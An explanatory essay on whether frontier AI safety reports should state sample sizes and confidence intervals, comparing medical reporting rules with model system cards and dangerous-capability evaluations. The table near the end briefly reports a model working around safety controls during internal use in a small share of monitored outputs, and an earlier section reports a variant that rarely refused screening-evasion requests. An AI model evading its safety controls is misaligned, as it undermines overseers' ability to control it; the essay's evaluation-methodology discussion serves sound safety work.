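# Should frontier AI safety reports be required to state sample sizes and confidence intervals, as medical papers are?

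## What do a sample size and a confidence interval tell the reader of an AI safety report?

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, test new models for dangerous abilities and harmful behavior before releasing them. They publish the results alongside the model in a model report, which many developers call a system card or model card. The results are often bare percentages, such as the share of virology questions a model answered correctly or the share of harmful requests it refused. A medical journal would expect the number of cases behind such a figure (the sample size) and a range showing how precise it is (the confidence interval). AI developers have no such custom. Whether they should be required to report these numbers depends partly on what the numbers would mean in an AI test, which is not obvious.

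### From test results to release decisions

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported their tests for chemical and biological risks. They think the main benefits of publishing such reports are that the public gets evidence for the developer's safety claims and outsiders can check the methods. Independent evaluators also do some of the testing. METR (2026) summarized its own pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic had a chance to edit the summary before printing it in the system card.

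Companies use the results to decide how to release a model. In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic divided its tests into two kinds. In a rule-out test, a low score is evidence that the model falls below some level of capability. A rule-in test has a higher bar, and a model that clears it has shown the capability. Anthropic ruled out what it called ASL-4 capabilities for Opus 4, which in biology meant substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons program. It could not rule out ASL-3 capabilities, meaning significant help to someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. It therefore released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution, and released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under the lighter ASL-2 standard.

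Test scores inform the choice of safeguards but don't strictly determine it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms, one for general use and one with looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that this model fell short of its higher biological threshold, but applied expanded biology safeguards anyway. An outsider's finding can also lead a developer to change a model before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of that OpenAI model that, with its separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them.

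### Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, on which developers score one model after another. This design almost guarantees a numerical result.

Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behavior or extract dangerous help, is more open-ended. For Opus 4, biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days in long conversations with the model. Anthropic set no fixed threshold for this exercise, and the experts instead wrote a detailed judgment of the risk. Automated red-teaming does yield counts. The security company Gray Swan ran an attacking program against Fable 5.1 with 200 queries, half harmful and half "dual-use" (usable for good or bad purposes), and Anthropic reported that the program extracted useful information on two of them. That count depends as much on the attacker's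 skill as on the model.

A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model, often by assigning them to groups at random. In the Opus 4 trial, groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Such trials are hard to run, and they were rare in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with running one.

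### Four counts under one name

"Sample size" means the number of units a result is based on. In a drug trial the units are usually patients, but in an AI test they can be items, runs, human participants or graders. A report can state the number of one of these and leave out another.

Items and runs are the easiest to confuse. A run is one attempt by a model at an item, or one pass through a whole benchmark. Anthropic ran Opus 4 ten times on a set of 42 hard programming problems, and it solved an average of 16.6 problems per run. Repeating the set makes the average for those 42 problems steadier, but the sample still contains only 42 problems. In another test from the same report, Opus 4 made 46 attempts at a single task, writing a program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file, and met the threshold in 15 of them. Another thousand attempts would measure its success rate on that task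 very precisely but would not show how well it does on other software engineering tasks.

Any test that involves people has a number of participants to report, even if they serve only as a comparison for the model. Anthropic compared its models with 57 human participants on a task on designing RNA sequences, but took only eight attempts from each model. A reader who used the 57 to judge the precision of a model's average would overestimate it.

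The number of graders is the count most easily forgotten. The September 2026 report also covers an exercise in which five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, planned a defense against an engineered crop disease. Independent experts graded the plans, but the description omits their number. That number matters because graders can disagree badly. In the chemistry red-teaming for the same model, two experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4.

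The items in a sample can also come in groups. One of Anthropic's tests on influence operations has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations from each. If conversations from the same scenario tend to go the same way, the effective sample size is less than 160, though usually more than 16. OpenAI's newest report describes a similar case, a forecasting test built from 21 unpublished experimental results that came from seven academics (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Results from the same laboratory may well resemble each other.

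Some results come with a margin of error but no sample size. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% (± 0.73%) of harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, but the table doesn't give the number of prompts. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, that would close most of these gaps. Developers would state the number of test items, the number of runs with a measure of uncertainty, and who the graders were. They would also describe any human comparison group.

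### Twenty-six out of thirty-three

A small benchmark in the Opus 4 report shows how a sample size and a confidence interval help a reader. Deloitte staff wrote 33 private questions on biological weapons, and outside experts marked the answers by hand. Anthropic set its threshold of concern at matching or beating human experts on 27 of the 33 questions (82%), and Opus 4 scored 17.

Suppose instead that a model had scored 26, or 79%, one question short of the threshold. A report that gave only the percentage would show the model just under the threshold.

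The 33 questions can be treated as a random sample from a large stock of similar ones. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to this sampling. For a simple proportion, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n is the number of items. Here it is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 33), or about 7 percentage points.

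A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are compatible with the observed score. The Wilson method, a standard one for proportions, includes every possible true rate for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors of that rate. For 26 out of 33, the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 89%, so the model's true rate could be well below the threshold or well above it. A reader who sees only "79%" can't distinguish this result from the same percentage on a test a hundred times as long.

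| Result | Score | 95% Wilson interval | 82% threshold inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 33 (the real score) | 52% | 35% to 67% | No |
| 26 of 33 (invented) | 79% | 62% to 89% | Yes |
| 260 of 330 (invented) | 79% | 74% to 83% | Yes |
| 2,600 of 3,300 (invented) | 79% | 77% to 80% | No |

In fairness to the developer, the score of 17 in the first row is far enough from the threshold, even with only 33 questions, that chance in the selection of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. The confidence interval doesn't account for two other problems. Anthropic itself warned that hand-marking made this test's scores unreliable, and Reed and colleagues point out that without a sample question, readers cannot tell whether the test requires recalling facts or planning.

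### What the 95% refers to

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is how often the method produces an interval that contains the true rate. If a thousand testers each drew 33 fresh questions and calculated an interval, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true rate, provided the method's assumptions held. Any single interval, such as "62% to 89%", either contains the true rate or does not, so it is a mistake to say there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies in that range. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) includes this mistake among 25 common misreadings.

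The confidence interval takes no account of earlier models. Two earlier Claude models had scored 18 on the same 33 questions, and a reader who knew that might reasonably doubt that the next model's true rate was as high as 89%. Statisticians who want to say how probable it is that the true rate lies in a given range have to include such background beliefs explicitly, as a prior distribution. They call the resulting range a credible interval.

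A p-value comes from the same reasoning but starts from a hypothesis. It is the probability, under a stated statistical model, of data at least as extreme as those observed. If the invented model's true rate were exactly at the threshold, 27 in 33, it would score 26 or lower about 39% of the time, so the one-sided p-value for that hypothesis is 0.39. A score of 26 would therefore be unremarkable for a model at the threshold, but this does not mean there is a 39% chance that the model is at the threshold. Greenland and colleagues warn against treating a large p-value as support for the hypothesis, because the same data usually fit many other hypotheses too.

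Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If a model could match or beat the experts on 85% of all such questions, it would reach 27 out of 33 in about 78% of tests. In the other 22%, a model above the threshold would appear to be below it. Power is mainly useful before the test, when a developer can already calculate it. Once the scores are in, the confidence interval is more informative.

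Effect size is how large a difference is, not whether a study detected one. In the uplift trial, participants averaged 25% without a model and 63% with Opus 4, a gap of 38 points, or a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. It still considered 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule out ASL-3 capabilities. A careful reader treats an estimate from such small groups in roughly the same way.

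Both averages were reported with "± 13%", which the trial's description does not define. If it is the spread of individual scores, then with nine people per group the 95% interval extends about 10 points either side of each average. If it is the standard error, the interval extends about 30 points either side. It could also be the half-width of the interval. A rule that required "uncertainty" without specifying which kind would therefore leave readers unable to tell how strong the evidence is.

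### Disclosing a number or reaching one

"Mandating sample sizes" can mean requiring developers to disclose them or requiring them to meet a minimum, and much of the disagreement depends on which is meant. Under a disclosure rule, the developer states how many items, runs, participants and graders a result rests on, whatever the numbers are. A benchmark of 33 questions complies as long as the report states that number. McCaslin and colleagues describe their standard as one for the quality of reporting, not of the tests themselves, and medical reporting guidelines work the same way. A minimum rule would require either a set number of units or a set precision.

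Disclosing a sample size usually takes a developer one line of text, because it already knows how many questions it asked, though in rare cases the number is itself sensitive. Meeting a required minimum sample size can take much more work, because the developer may need a different test. To narrow the interval around 79% to about five points either side, the bioweapons benchmark would need roughly 260 questions, almost eight times as many as it has, and specialists would have to write and mark them. The rule would also have to define what counts as one sample. If it only asked for 300 "samples", a developer could comply by putting the same 33 questions to the model ten times. For a test that consists of three days of expert conversation, there is no obvious unit to count.

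Disclosure has the opposite weakness, since it does not improve a poor test. Requiring a confidence interval partly makes up for this. A developer that had to print "62% to 89%" beside a threshold of 82% would not have met any minimum standard, but it would struggle to claim that the test had ruled the capability out, because the interval extends above the threshold.

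## What do medical reporting rules require, and what did they change?

Medical journals have given authors written rules on statistics since the early 1980s, and nearly all of them are disclosure rules. The main checklists ask authors to state their sample size and explain how they determined it. Researchers have since found that confidence intervals have become common, but sample-size justifications are still often missing or incomplete.

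### What a trial report must contain

The best-known of these rules is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a guideline for randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. It dates from 1996. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has a checklist of 30 items and a diagram that tracks how many participants reached each stage of the trial. It presents the items as the minimum an article should contain.

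Under the CONSORT checklist, authors explain how they determined the sample size, "including all assumptions supporting the sample size calculation" (item 16a). They state how many people they assigned to each group, how many of those received the intended treatment and how many they analyzed (item 22a). For every primary and secondary outcome, they give the number of participants analyzed, the result in each group, and the effect size with its precision, "such as 95% confidence interval" (item 26). For outcomes that either happen or don't, such as death, they give the effect in both absolute and relative terms.

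The sample-size item calls for reasoning as well as a number. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* includes a model answer from a trial of an add-on treatment for poor eyesight. The researchers assumed that 55% of patients would improve under standard care, and they wanted at least 90% power to detect a rise of 19 percentage points, with a 5% chance of a false positive. Allowing for the loss of about 7% of patients during the trial, they aimed for 150 per group.

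A reader can check this. A standard formula for the number of patients per group is

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-positive rate and 1.28 from the 90% power. With rates of 0.55 and 0.74 it gives about 128. A common adjustment for whole-number counts, the continuity correction, raises this to about 138, and the allowance for lost patients brings it to 149. The check also turns up a small slip. The published sentence puts the new success rate at 75%, a rise of 20 points, which would have needed only about 133 patients per group.

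The target difference is the most useful part of such a statement, because it shows which effects the trial was probably too small to detect. To find a rise half as large, the eye researchers would have needed more than four times as many patients. Authors also have to explain any change of plan. In another example, researchers testing a hip treatment raised their recruitment target from 120 to 214 participants after an interim look showed that scores varied more than they had assumed. According to the CONSORT guidance, calculating power after the results are in has no value and may mislead readers.

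The same guidance illustrates item 26 with a trial of early and delayed treatment in newborns. In the early group, 429 of 1,344 babies (31.9%) died or still depended on oxygen at the expected date of delivery, against 514 of 1,346 (38.2%) in the delayed group. The risk ratio was 0.84 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93), and the risk difference was 6.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 9.9). Doctors and lay readers tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure. Both intervals here are for the comparison between the groups, but authors often mistakenly give an interval for each group and none for the difference, which is usually what the trial set out to measure.

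### Diagnostic tests and general advice to authors

Studies of medical tests have their own checklist, STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). Researchers apply a test to people whose condition they establish by a more reliable method, and count how often the test is right. These studies are more like AI benchmarks than drug trials are.

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items to report in studies of diagnostic tests. They include the test's accuracy with its precision, a table of raw counts that compares test results with the true conditions, and the "intended sample size and how it was determined". Bossuyt and colleagues added the sample size item in 2015 because readers want to know what precision the researchers had planned for and whether they recruited as many people as they intended.

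The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) gives more general advice in *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal*. It tells authors to present findings, "when possible", with indicators of uncertainty such as confidence intervals, and not to rely solely on p-values, which show neither the size of an effect nor the precision of the estimate. It also tells them to report the absolute numbers behind any percentage, a rule that would by itself end the bare percentages in AI safety reports.

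The committee's sentence on uncertainty already had its present wording in 1988, when Bailar and Mosteller explained the statistical guidelines to authors. Statistics is not among the sections the committee revised in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026).

Thomas Lang and Douglas Altman wrote the SAMPL guidelines (Statistical Analyses and Methods in the Published Literature, 2013) to cover details that the broader documents leave out. Under them, authors should give the total sample and group sizes for each analysis and the numerator and denominator of every percentage. They should not use the standard error to describe how much individual results vary. The usual measure of that variation is the standard deviation (SD), which they should report as "mean (SD)", without the "±" sign. If Anthropic had followed this convention in its bioweapons uplift trial, readers would know what the "± 13%" beside each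 average meant.

### The New England Journal's stricter policy

In July 2019 the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) issued a more demanding policy, much of which is reproduced in *The NEJM Issues New Guidelines on Statistical Reporting* (Mayo, 2019). Under the policy, authors submit the original protocol and analysis plan with the article, justify any analysis that departs from the protocol, and report a confidence interval for the effect with every significance test.

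The policy is strictest about multiple comparisons. If a treatment does nothing and researchers test it on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Authors who did not plan a correction for this may not report p-values for their secondary outcomes. They give estimates with 95% intervals instead, and warn readers that the inferences may not be reproducible.

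Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, approved of the restriction on p-values but objected to allowing uncorrected intervals. A 95% interval excludes exactly the values that the matching test would reject at the 5% level. Twenty uncorrected intervals therefore carry the same risk of a false finding as twenty uncorrected p-values, and a warning in the methods section doesn't remove it. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert replied under the post that the correction itself was misguided, because there are no objective grounds for deciding which tests belong to one set. That problem would come up in any report with dozens of test results.

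As an exception, the editors let authors test for side effects without correcting for the number of tests. The editors would rather accept more false alarms than miss a problem in a particular organ.

### Whether any rule sets a minimum

None of these guidelines sets a minimum sample size. Under the CONSORT guidance, a trial should be large enough to have a high probability of detecting an important difference, but the researchers choose the difference and the power, and need only state them in the article. A journal can still reject a small study, and an ethics committee can object to one that puts patients at risk without any prospect of an answer, but they decide case by case.

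Drug regulators do use fixed numbers for one purpose, which is assessing the safety of long-term drugs. Under guideline E1 (1994) of the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation, a company that develops a drug for long-term use in a non-life-threatening condition should normally give it to about 1,500 people in total. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and at least 100 for a year. The regulators based the last number on the size of risk they wanted to exclude. If 100 people take a drug for a year and none of them has a given serious reaction, the true yearly rate is probably no higher than about 3%. The regulators allow exceptions that call for more people or fewer.

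### The American Statistical Association's six principles

People who argue for better statistical reporting often cite the 2016 statement on p-values by the American Statistical Association (ASA), a professional society. Ronald Wasserstein and Nicole Lazar edited the statement, which sets out six principles:

1. A p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model. The model usually includes a "null hypothesis", such as no difference between two groups, and many background assumptions. A small p-value may mean that one of those assumptions is wrong.
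2. A p-value is neither the probability that the hypothesis is true nor the probability that chance alone produced the data.
3. Nobody should base a scientific conclusion, or a business or policy decision, only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The design of the study, the quality of the measurements and outside evidence matter too.
4. Proper inference requires full reporting. Researchers should disclose how many hypotheses they explored, how they decided what data to collect, and every analysis they ran. A reader who sees only the one striking result out of many can't interpret its p-value.
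5. A p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect. With a large enough sample a trivial effect yields a tiny p-value, and with a small one a large effect may yield an unimpressive p-value.
6. By itself, a p-value is not a good measure of evidence. A value near 0.05 is only weak evidence against the null hypothesis, and a large value is not evidence in its favor.

The ASA statement is advice. The ASA has no authority over medical journals, regulators or AI companies, and it attached no penalty or checklist to the principles. The statement also says little about confidence intervals, which appear near the end in a list of approaches that some statisticians use to supplement or replace p-values. The list also includes Bayesian methods. The statement notes that all of these approaches rely on further assumptions, though they may address the size of an effect and its uncertainty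 more directly. Someone who wants AI developers to disclose every test they ran can fairly cite the fourth principle, but none of the principles would require developers to report a confidence interval.

### The dispute that followed

In March 2019, Wasserstein, Lazar and Allen Schirm recommended in an editorial for *The American Statistician* that researchers abandon declarations of statistical significance, a step that the 2016 statement, they wrote, had "stopped just short" of recommending. The same month, more than 800 researchers signed a *Nature* commentary by Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane with a similar message. The three objected to sorting results into significant and non-significant, but did not want to ban p-values. They recommended that researchers discuss what all the values inside an interval would mean in practice, especially its two ends.

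The NEJM declined to go along, as Mayo's *5-year review* (2024) recounts. Its editors argued that doctors and regulators must make yes-or-no decisions about treatments, and that carefully set thresholds have a role in those decisions. Some statisticians also worried that readers would take the 2019 editorial for official ASA policy. Karen Kafadar, the association's president that year, appointed a task force, which concluded in 2021 that p-values and significance tests, properly applied and interpreted, are important tools that researchers should not abandon. The task force also said that capturing the uncertainty of a result is critical, and that no single measure of uncertainty serves all purposes.

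The two sides disagree more about drawing verdicts from the numbers than about reporting them. Both want readers to see how large an effect is and how uncertain the estimate is, so a rule that required only sample sizes and intervals could stand whichever side prevails. A rule requiring developers to call a model safe when p exceeds 0.05 would contradict both the 2016 statement and its critics' reading of it.

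### Who enforces the rules

Journal editors are the first who can enforce reporting rules, because they can refuse to publish a paper, but in practice they mostly just recommend the rules. The ICMJE only encourages journals to ask authors to follow CONSORT and STARD. Hardwicke, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues, in *Statistical Guidance to Authors at Top-Ranked Journals Across 22 Scientific Disciplines*, read the author instructions of 330 journals, 15 from each field. Of these, 26% explicitly endorsed confidence intervals, and a fifth endorsed sample-size justifications. All 15 clinical medicine journals offered some statistical guidance, while none in computer science or mathematics did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to computer science, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which the survey didn't cover.

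Enforcing a reporting rule also requires someone who can tell whether an article follows it. Some medical journals send articles to a statistician as well as to experts on the disease. Of the 107 biomedical journals that answered a 2020 survey by Tom Hardwicke and Steven Goodman, only 23% used a specialist statistical reviewer for every article, and 34% rarely or never used one.

Trial registration has more force. ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* require researchers to enter a trial in a public registry by the time the first patient enrolls. Otherwise, member journals will normally not consider an article about the trial, and exceptions should be rare. The entry has 24 mandatory fields, and registries that let sponsors keep entries private don't count.

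Registration lets outsiders compare the plan with the published result, and the two often differ. According to the CONSORT guidance, a comparison of 102 trials with their protocols found that researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome in 62% of them. Readers could not have detected this without the protocols. Confidence intervals would not have helped, because an interval around a hand-picked outcome looks the same as any other.

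Regulators have the most power. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States submits its protocols and individual patient data to the Food and Drug Administration, whose statisticians can repeat the analysis. The agency can refuse approval if the evidence is too weak.

A separate US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion or face daily fines. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results for 41% of them on time and for 64% in total, and the government had not yet fined anyone.

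### The same rules applied to language models

Medical researchers now test the same language models that appear in AI safety reports, for example by asking them for diagnoses or health advice. Guideline writers have responded with new checklists. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) extends an older guideline on medical prediction models to studies of large language models. Researchers who follow its 19 main items identify the exact model and version and describe their prompts. CHART (2025) is a 12-item checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice, and it includes an item on how the researchers determined the sample size.

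STARD also has an AI version, STARD-AI (2025). *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of AI reporting guidelines, lists several of its limitations. The added items make it long enough to discourage authors, it may become outdated as the technology changes, and it gives authors no detailed instructions. Its effect also depends on whether researchers, journals and regulators adopt it.

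These checklists apply only to studies that researchers submit to medical journals. If a hospital team tests whether a model can triage patients, an editor may ask how the team chose the number of cases. The developer publishes its own safety tests of the same model in a model report, which no journal editor sees before publication.

### How far the rules changed reporting

The largest body of evidence concerns journals that endorse CONSORT. A 2012 Cochrane systematic review pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. According to Hopewell and colleagues' summary of the review, articles in endorsing journals reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than articles in other journals. Only five of those differences were statistically significant. The comparison also cannot establish cause, because journals that endorse CONSORT may already attract better authors and more careful reviewers.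 The first STARD checklist had a similarly modest effect. Bossuyt and colleagues cite an average gain of 1.4 items per article after its publication in 2003, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 2.2.

Endorsement is a weak form of rule. The journal *Radiology* offers a better test because, after endorsing STARD in 2003, it made reporting checklists mandatory in February 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*, scored 39 articles from 2015 and 27 from 2019 on 29 of the STARD items. The median score rose from 18.0 to 19.5, but the change varied widely between items.

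| Information in the article | 2015, STARD recommended | 2019, STARD mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram of participant flow | 38% | 96% |
| How the researchers selected the sample | 56% | 93% |
| Baseline characteristics of participants | 62% | 93% |
| Accuracy with its precision (such as a 95% interval) | 95% | 100% |
| Intended sample size and how they determined it | 5% | 11% |
| Table of test results against true conditions | 5% | 11% |

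Fewer than half of the articles included a flow diagram before the journal required the checklist, and nearly all did afterwards. Nearly all articles already reported precision, so there was little room for improvement. Justifications of the sample size stayed rare, appearing in 2 of 39 articles before the change and 3 of 27 afterwards. The 95% Wilson intervals for those shares are about 1% to 17% and 4% to 28%, which overlap too much to show whether the rule had any effect on this item. The study also had no comparison journal, so other changes between 2015 and 2019 may explain part of the improvement in other items.

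One likely reason for the difference is that an editor can see whether an article has a flow diagram, while a missing sample-size calculation is easier to overlook. Authors who never made that calculation also can't honestly add it when they write the paper, but they could say they didn't make one. Many diagnostic studies use whatever patient records a hospital already has, and "we used all available cases" is a legitimate explanation of their sample size.

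The *BMJ* has had more success with a rule that accepts such an answer. Since 2014 it has required authors to state how patients or the public helped with the study, and its sister journals followed from 2018. According to the CONSORT guidance, a 2023 study found the required statement in about 80% of trial reports on chronic conditions in these journals. Where journals don't require a statement, an estimated 0% to 5% of trial reports mention patient or public involvement. Only around 40% of the statements in the *BMJ* and its sister journals described any involvement, so the rule got most authors to address the matter even when there was no involvement to report.

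### Sample-size calculations that don't add up

Drug and treatment trials are better than diagnostic studies at reporting how they chose their sample size. Pierre Charles and colleagues (2009) examined 215 trials published in six leading general medical journals in 2005 and 2006. Only 5% gave no sample-size calculation, but 43% left out some of the figures needed to repeat it. Charles and colleagues redid the calculation for the 157 trials that gave enough detail, and for 30% of these their answer differed from the published one by more than 10%. Only 34% of all the trials reported every figure needed, calculated the sample size correctly and made accurate assumptions about the control group.

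Many of the sample size calculations were wrong or rested on poor guesses, and some researchers probably worked backwards from the number of patients they could afford. But Charles and colleagues could catch these errors only because the papers included the assumptions behind the calculations.

Diagnostic studies often omit information that readers need to check them. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 articles from 2015 and 2019 in *European Radiology*, a journal that endorsed the STARD reporting checklist but did not require it, and found that fewer than 20% explained their sample size. Authors may barely know the checklist exists. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* covers 74 ultrasound studies, of which only five mentioned following STARD. On average, they reported about 20 of the 30 items.

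### Intervals that authors print and ignore

Confidence intervals spread more widely, in large part because the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, an editor at the *American Journal of Public Health* in the 1980s, pressed authors to report them in place of p-values. In *Editors Can Lead Researchers to Confidence Intervals, but Can't Make Them Think*, Fiona Fidler and colleagues (2004) examined 594 of the journal's articles from 1982 to 2000. The share that relied on p-values alone fell from 63% to 5%, and the share with confidence intervals rose from 10% to 54%. Yet authors reasoned as before, and very few referred to the intervals when they discussed their results.

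Reporting advice seems to work more slowly when no editor insists on it. *The null hypothesis significance test in health sciences research (1995-2006)* covers 869 articles from health journals. The share that reported p-values without confidence intervals fell from about 41% to 21% over the period, but most of the clinical articles still did not follow the ICMJE's recommendation.

Statistical reporting improved even less in two physiology and pharmacology journals after they issued joint advice in 2011. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite editorial advice* found no substantial improvement over the next four years. About 80% of the papers with error bars used the standard error of the mean, which produces the shortest bars of the usual options and shows little about how individual results vary.

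Many readers of a medical paper read only the abstract. In *Evolution of Reporting P Values in the Biomedical Literature*, David Chavalarias and colleagues (2016) searched millions of abstracts by computer and found that the share with a p-value rose from 7.3% in 1990 to 15.6% in 2014. They also read a random sample by hand. Of the 796 abstracts in it that reported data, 15.7% contained a p-value and only 2.3% contained a confidence interval. The sample included laboratory biology and other fields where CONSORT doesn't apply.

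The figures are much better in specialist clinical journals. Stang and Schmidt (2022), in *Reporting of Statistical Inference in Abstracts of Major Cancer Journals*, found that most abstracts from 2016 to 2020 that reported any statistical inference included confidence intervals, and that intervals were more common in journals that required authors to follow reporting guidelines. Even so, 24% gave only the word "significant" or "nonsignificant". *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts* found intervals in 52% of abstracts in HIV journals from 2017 to 2022. The share varied widely by journal, reaching 89% in *The Lancet HIV*.

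Published intervals can also be biased toward significant results. Barnett and Wren (2019), in *Examination of CIs in health and medical journals from 1976 to 2019*, collected more than 968,000 intervals from abstracts, all for ratios such as the risk ratio. A ratio of 1 means no effect, so a result is barely significant when its interval just excludes 1. If researchers had published whatever they found, about as many intervals should have just excluded 1 as just included it. Barnett and Wren found an excess of intervals that just excluded it. Presumably, some researchers had tried several analyses until one reached significance, and others had left their non-significant results unpublished.

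## What do frontier AI safety reports state now?

Medical researchers have audited thousands of articles for sample sizes and confidence intervals, but there is much less evidence on AI safety reports. The most careful audit covers only the chemical and biological benchmarks in three model reports from spring 2025. More recent reports present uncertainty inconsistently, even within a single section. In one Anthropic report from September 2026, some biology results have a labeled 95% interval, while others a page away have no measure of uncertainty.

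### Three model reports against a checklist

Reed and two colleagues, all of whom had helped write the STREAM reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, compared three reports with it: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these companies because they had publicly committed to testing for these risks and published an unusual amount of detail. Some other developers had published no report on their flagship model, or too little for a useful comparison, so the results describe the industry's better reports.

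For most benchmarks, two of the auditors independently rated each applicable criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and wrote down their reasons. Only one auditor did this for the Gemini report, for lack of time. All three then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. They sent their ratings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the ratings. Reed and colleagues accept that others applying the same criteria could reasonably reach different ratings.

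Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partially satisfied by at least one report, including eight that were fully satisfied. No report satisfied the other seven, even partially. These figures use the best result on each criterion from any of the three companies, so they overstate how well each report did. In the o3 report, a test on laboratory protocols at least partially satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and a set of long-form questions on biological risk satisfied 8 of 22. No benchmark in the Opus 4 report satisfied more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report satisfied more than 5 of 19.

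All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot virology experiments. Only Google DeepMind labeled the confidence intervals on its result, so readers of the other two reports couldn't tell how precise the scores were. But Google DeepMind's Gemini report left out the scores of human experts, which the other two companies gave, so its readers couldn't tell whether the model's score was high.

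Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published sources to Google DeepMind's chart of six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. The report already included the intervals, but they became informative about risk only when they could be compared with expert scores. The only report to label its intervals on the virology test also met the fewest criteria overall, which counts against treating intervals as a sign of good reporting.

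The audit can't show what share of all results had an interval, because STREAM covers measures of uncertainty and the number of runs in a single criterion, and the totals don't separate out reports that give only one of them. The number of test items has its own criterion, and Reed and colleagues think developers who leave it out could often find it in the benchmark's original paper.

The seven unmet criteria are harder to fix. No report gave an example question from a benchmark, fully described how testers had prompted and equipped the model, or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. Companies may have security or commercial reasons for omitting the first two, and Reed and colleagues suggest redacting an example question or letting a trusted outsider check the details. On the third, Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't explain how it would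 reach a verdict if some results were above their thresholds and others below.

Reed and colleagues had the overall impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. Their audit excluded cyber and misalignment tests, red-teaming and human uplift studies.

### Inside one report from 2026

Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. Five of its safety results come with the following statistics in the text or caption:

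| Result for Mythos 5.1 | Sample size given | Interval | Level and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test: score of 0.58 | Neither questions nor runs | Yes | 95%, bootstrap |
| Two long virology tasks: scores of 0.81 and 0.87 | Two tasks, but not the number of runs | No | None |
| Evading DNA screening: all criteria met for 1 of 10 pathogens | Ten pathogens, but not the number of runs | Yes | 95%, bootstrap |
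| Crop-disease exercise: 7 of 9 participants thought the task impossible without the model | Nine participants | No | None |
| Working around safety controls during internal use: "fewer than 0.01%" of monitored outputs | Number of outputs not in the summary | No | None |

The virology result is reported almost as a medical journal would want. The caption gives the interval's confidence level and the method used to calculate it, the bootstrap, which recalculates a score on many random resamples of the data. It doesn't state whether Anthropic resampled the questions or the model's repeated attempts at them. Resampling the questions indicates how much the score might change with a different set of questions, while resampling the attempts indicates only how consistent the model is on this set. The report refers to earlier system cards for details of the test.

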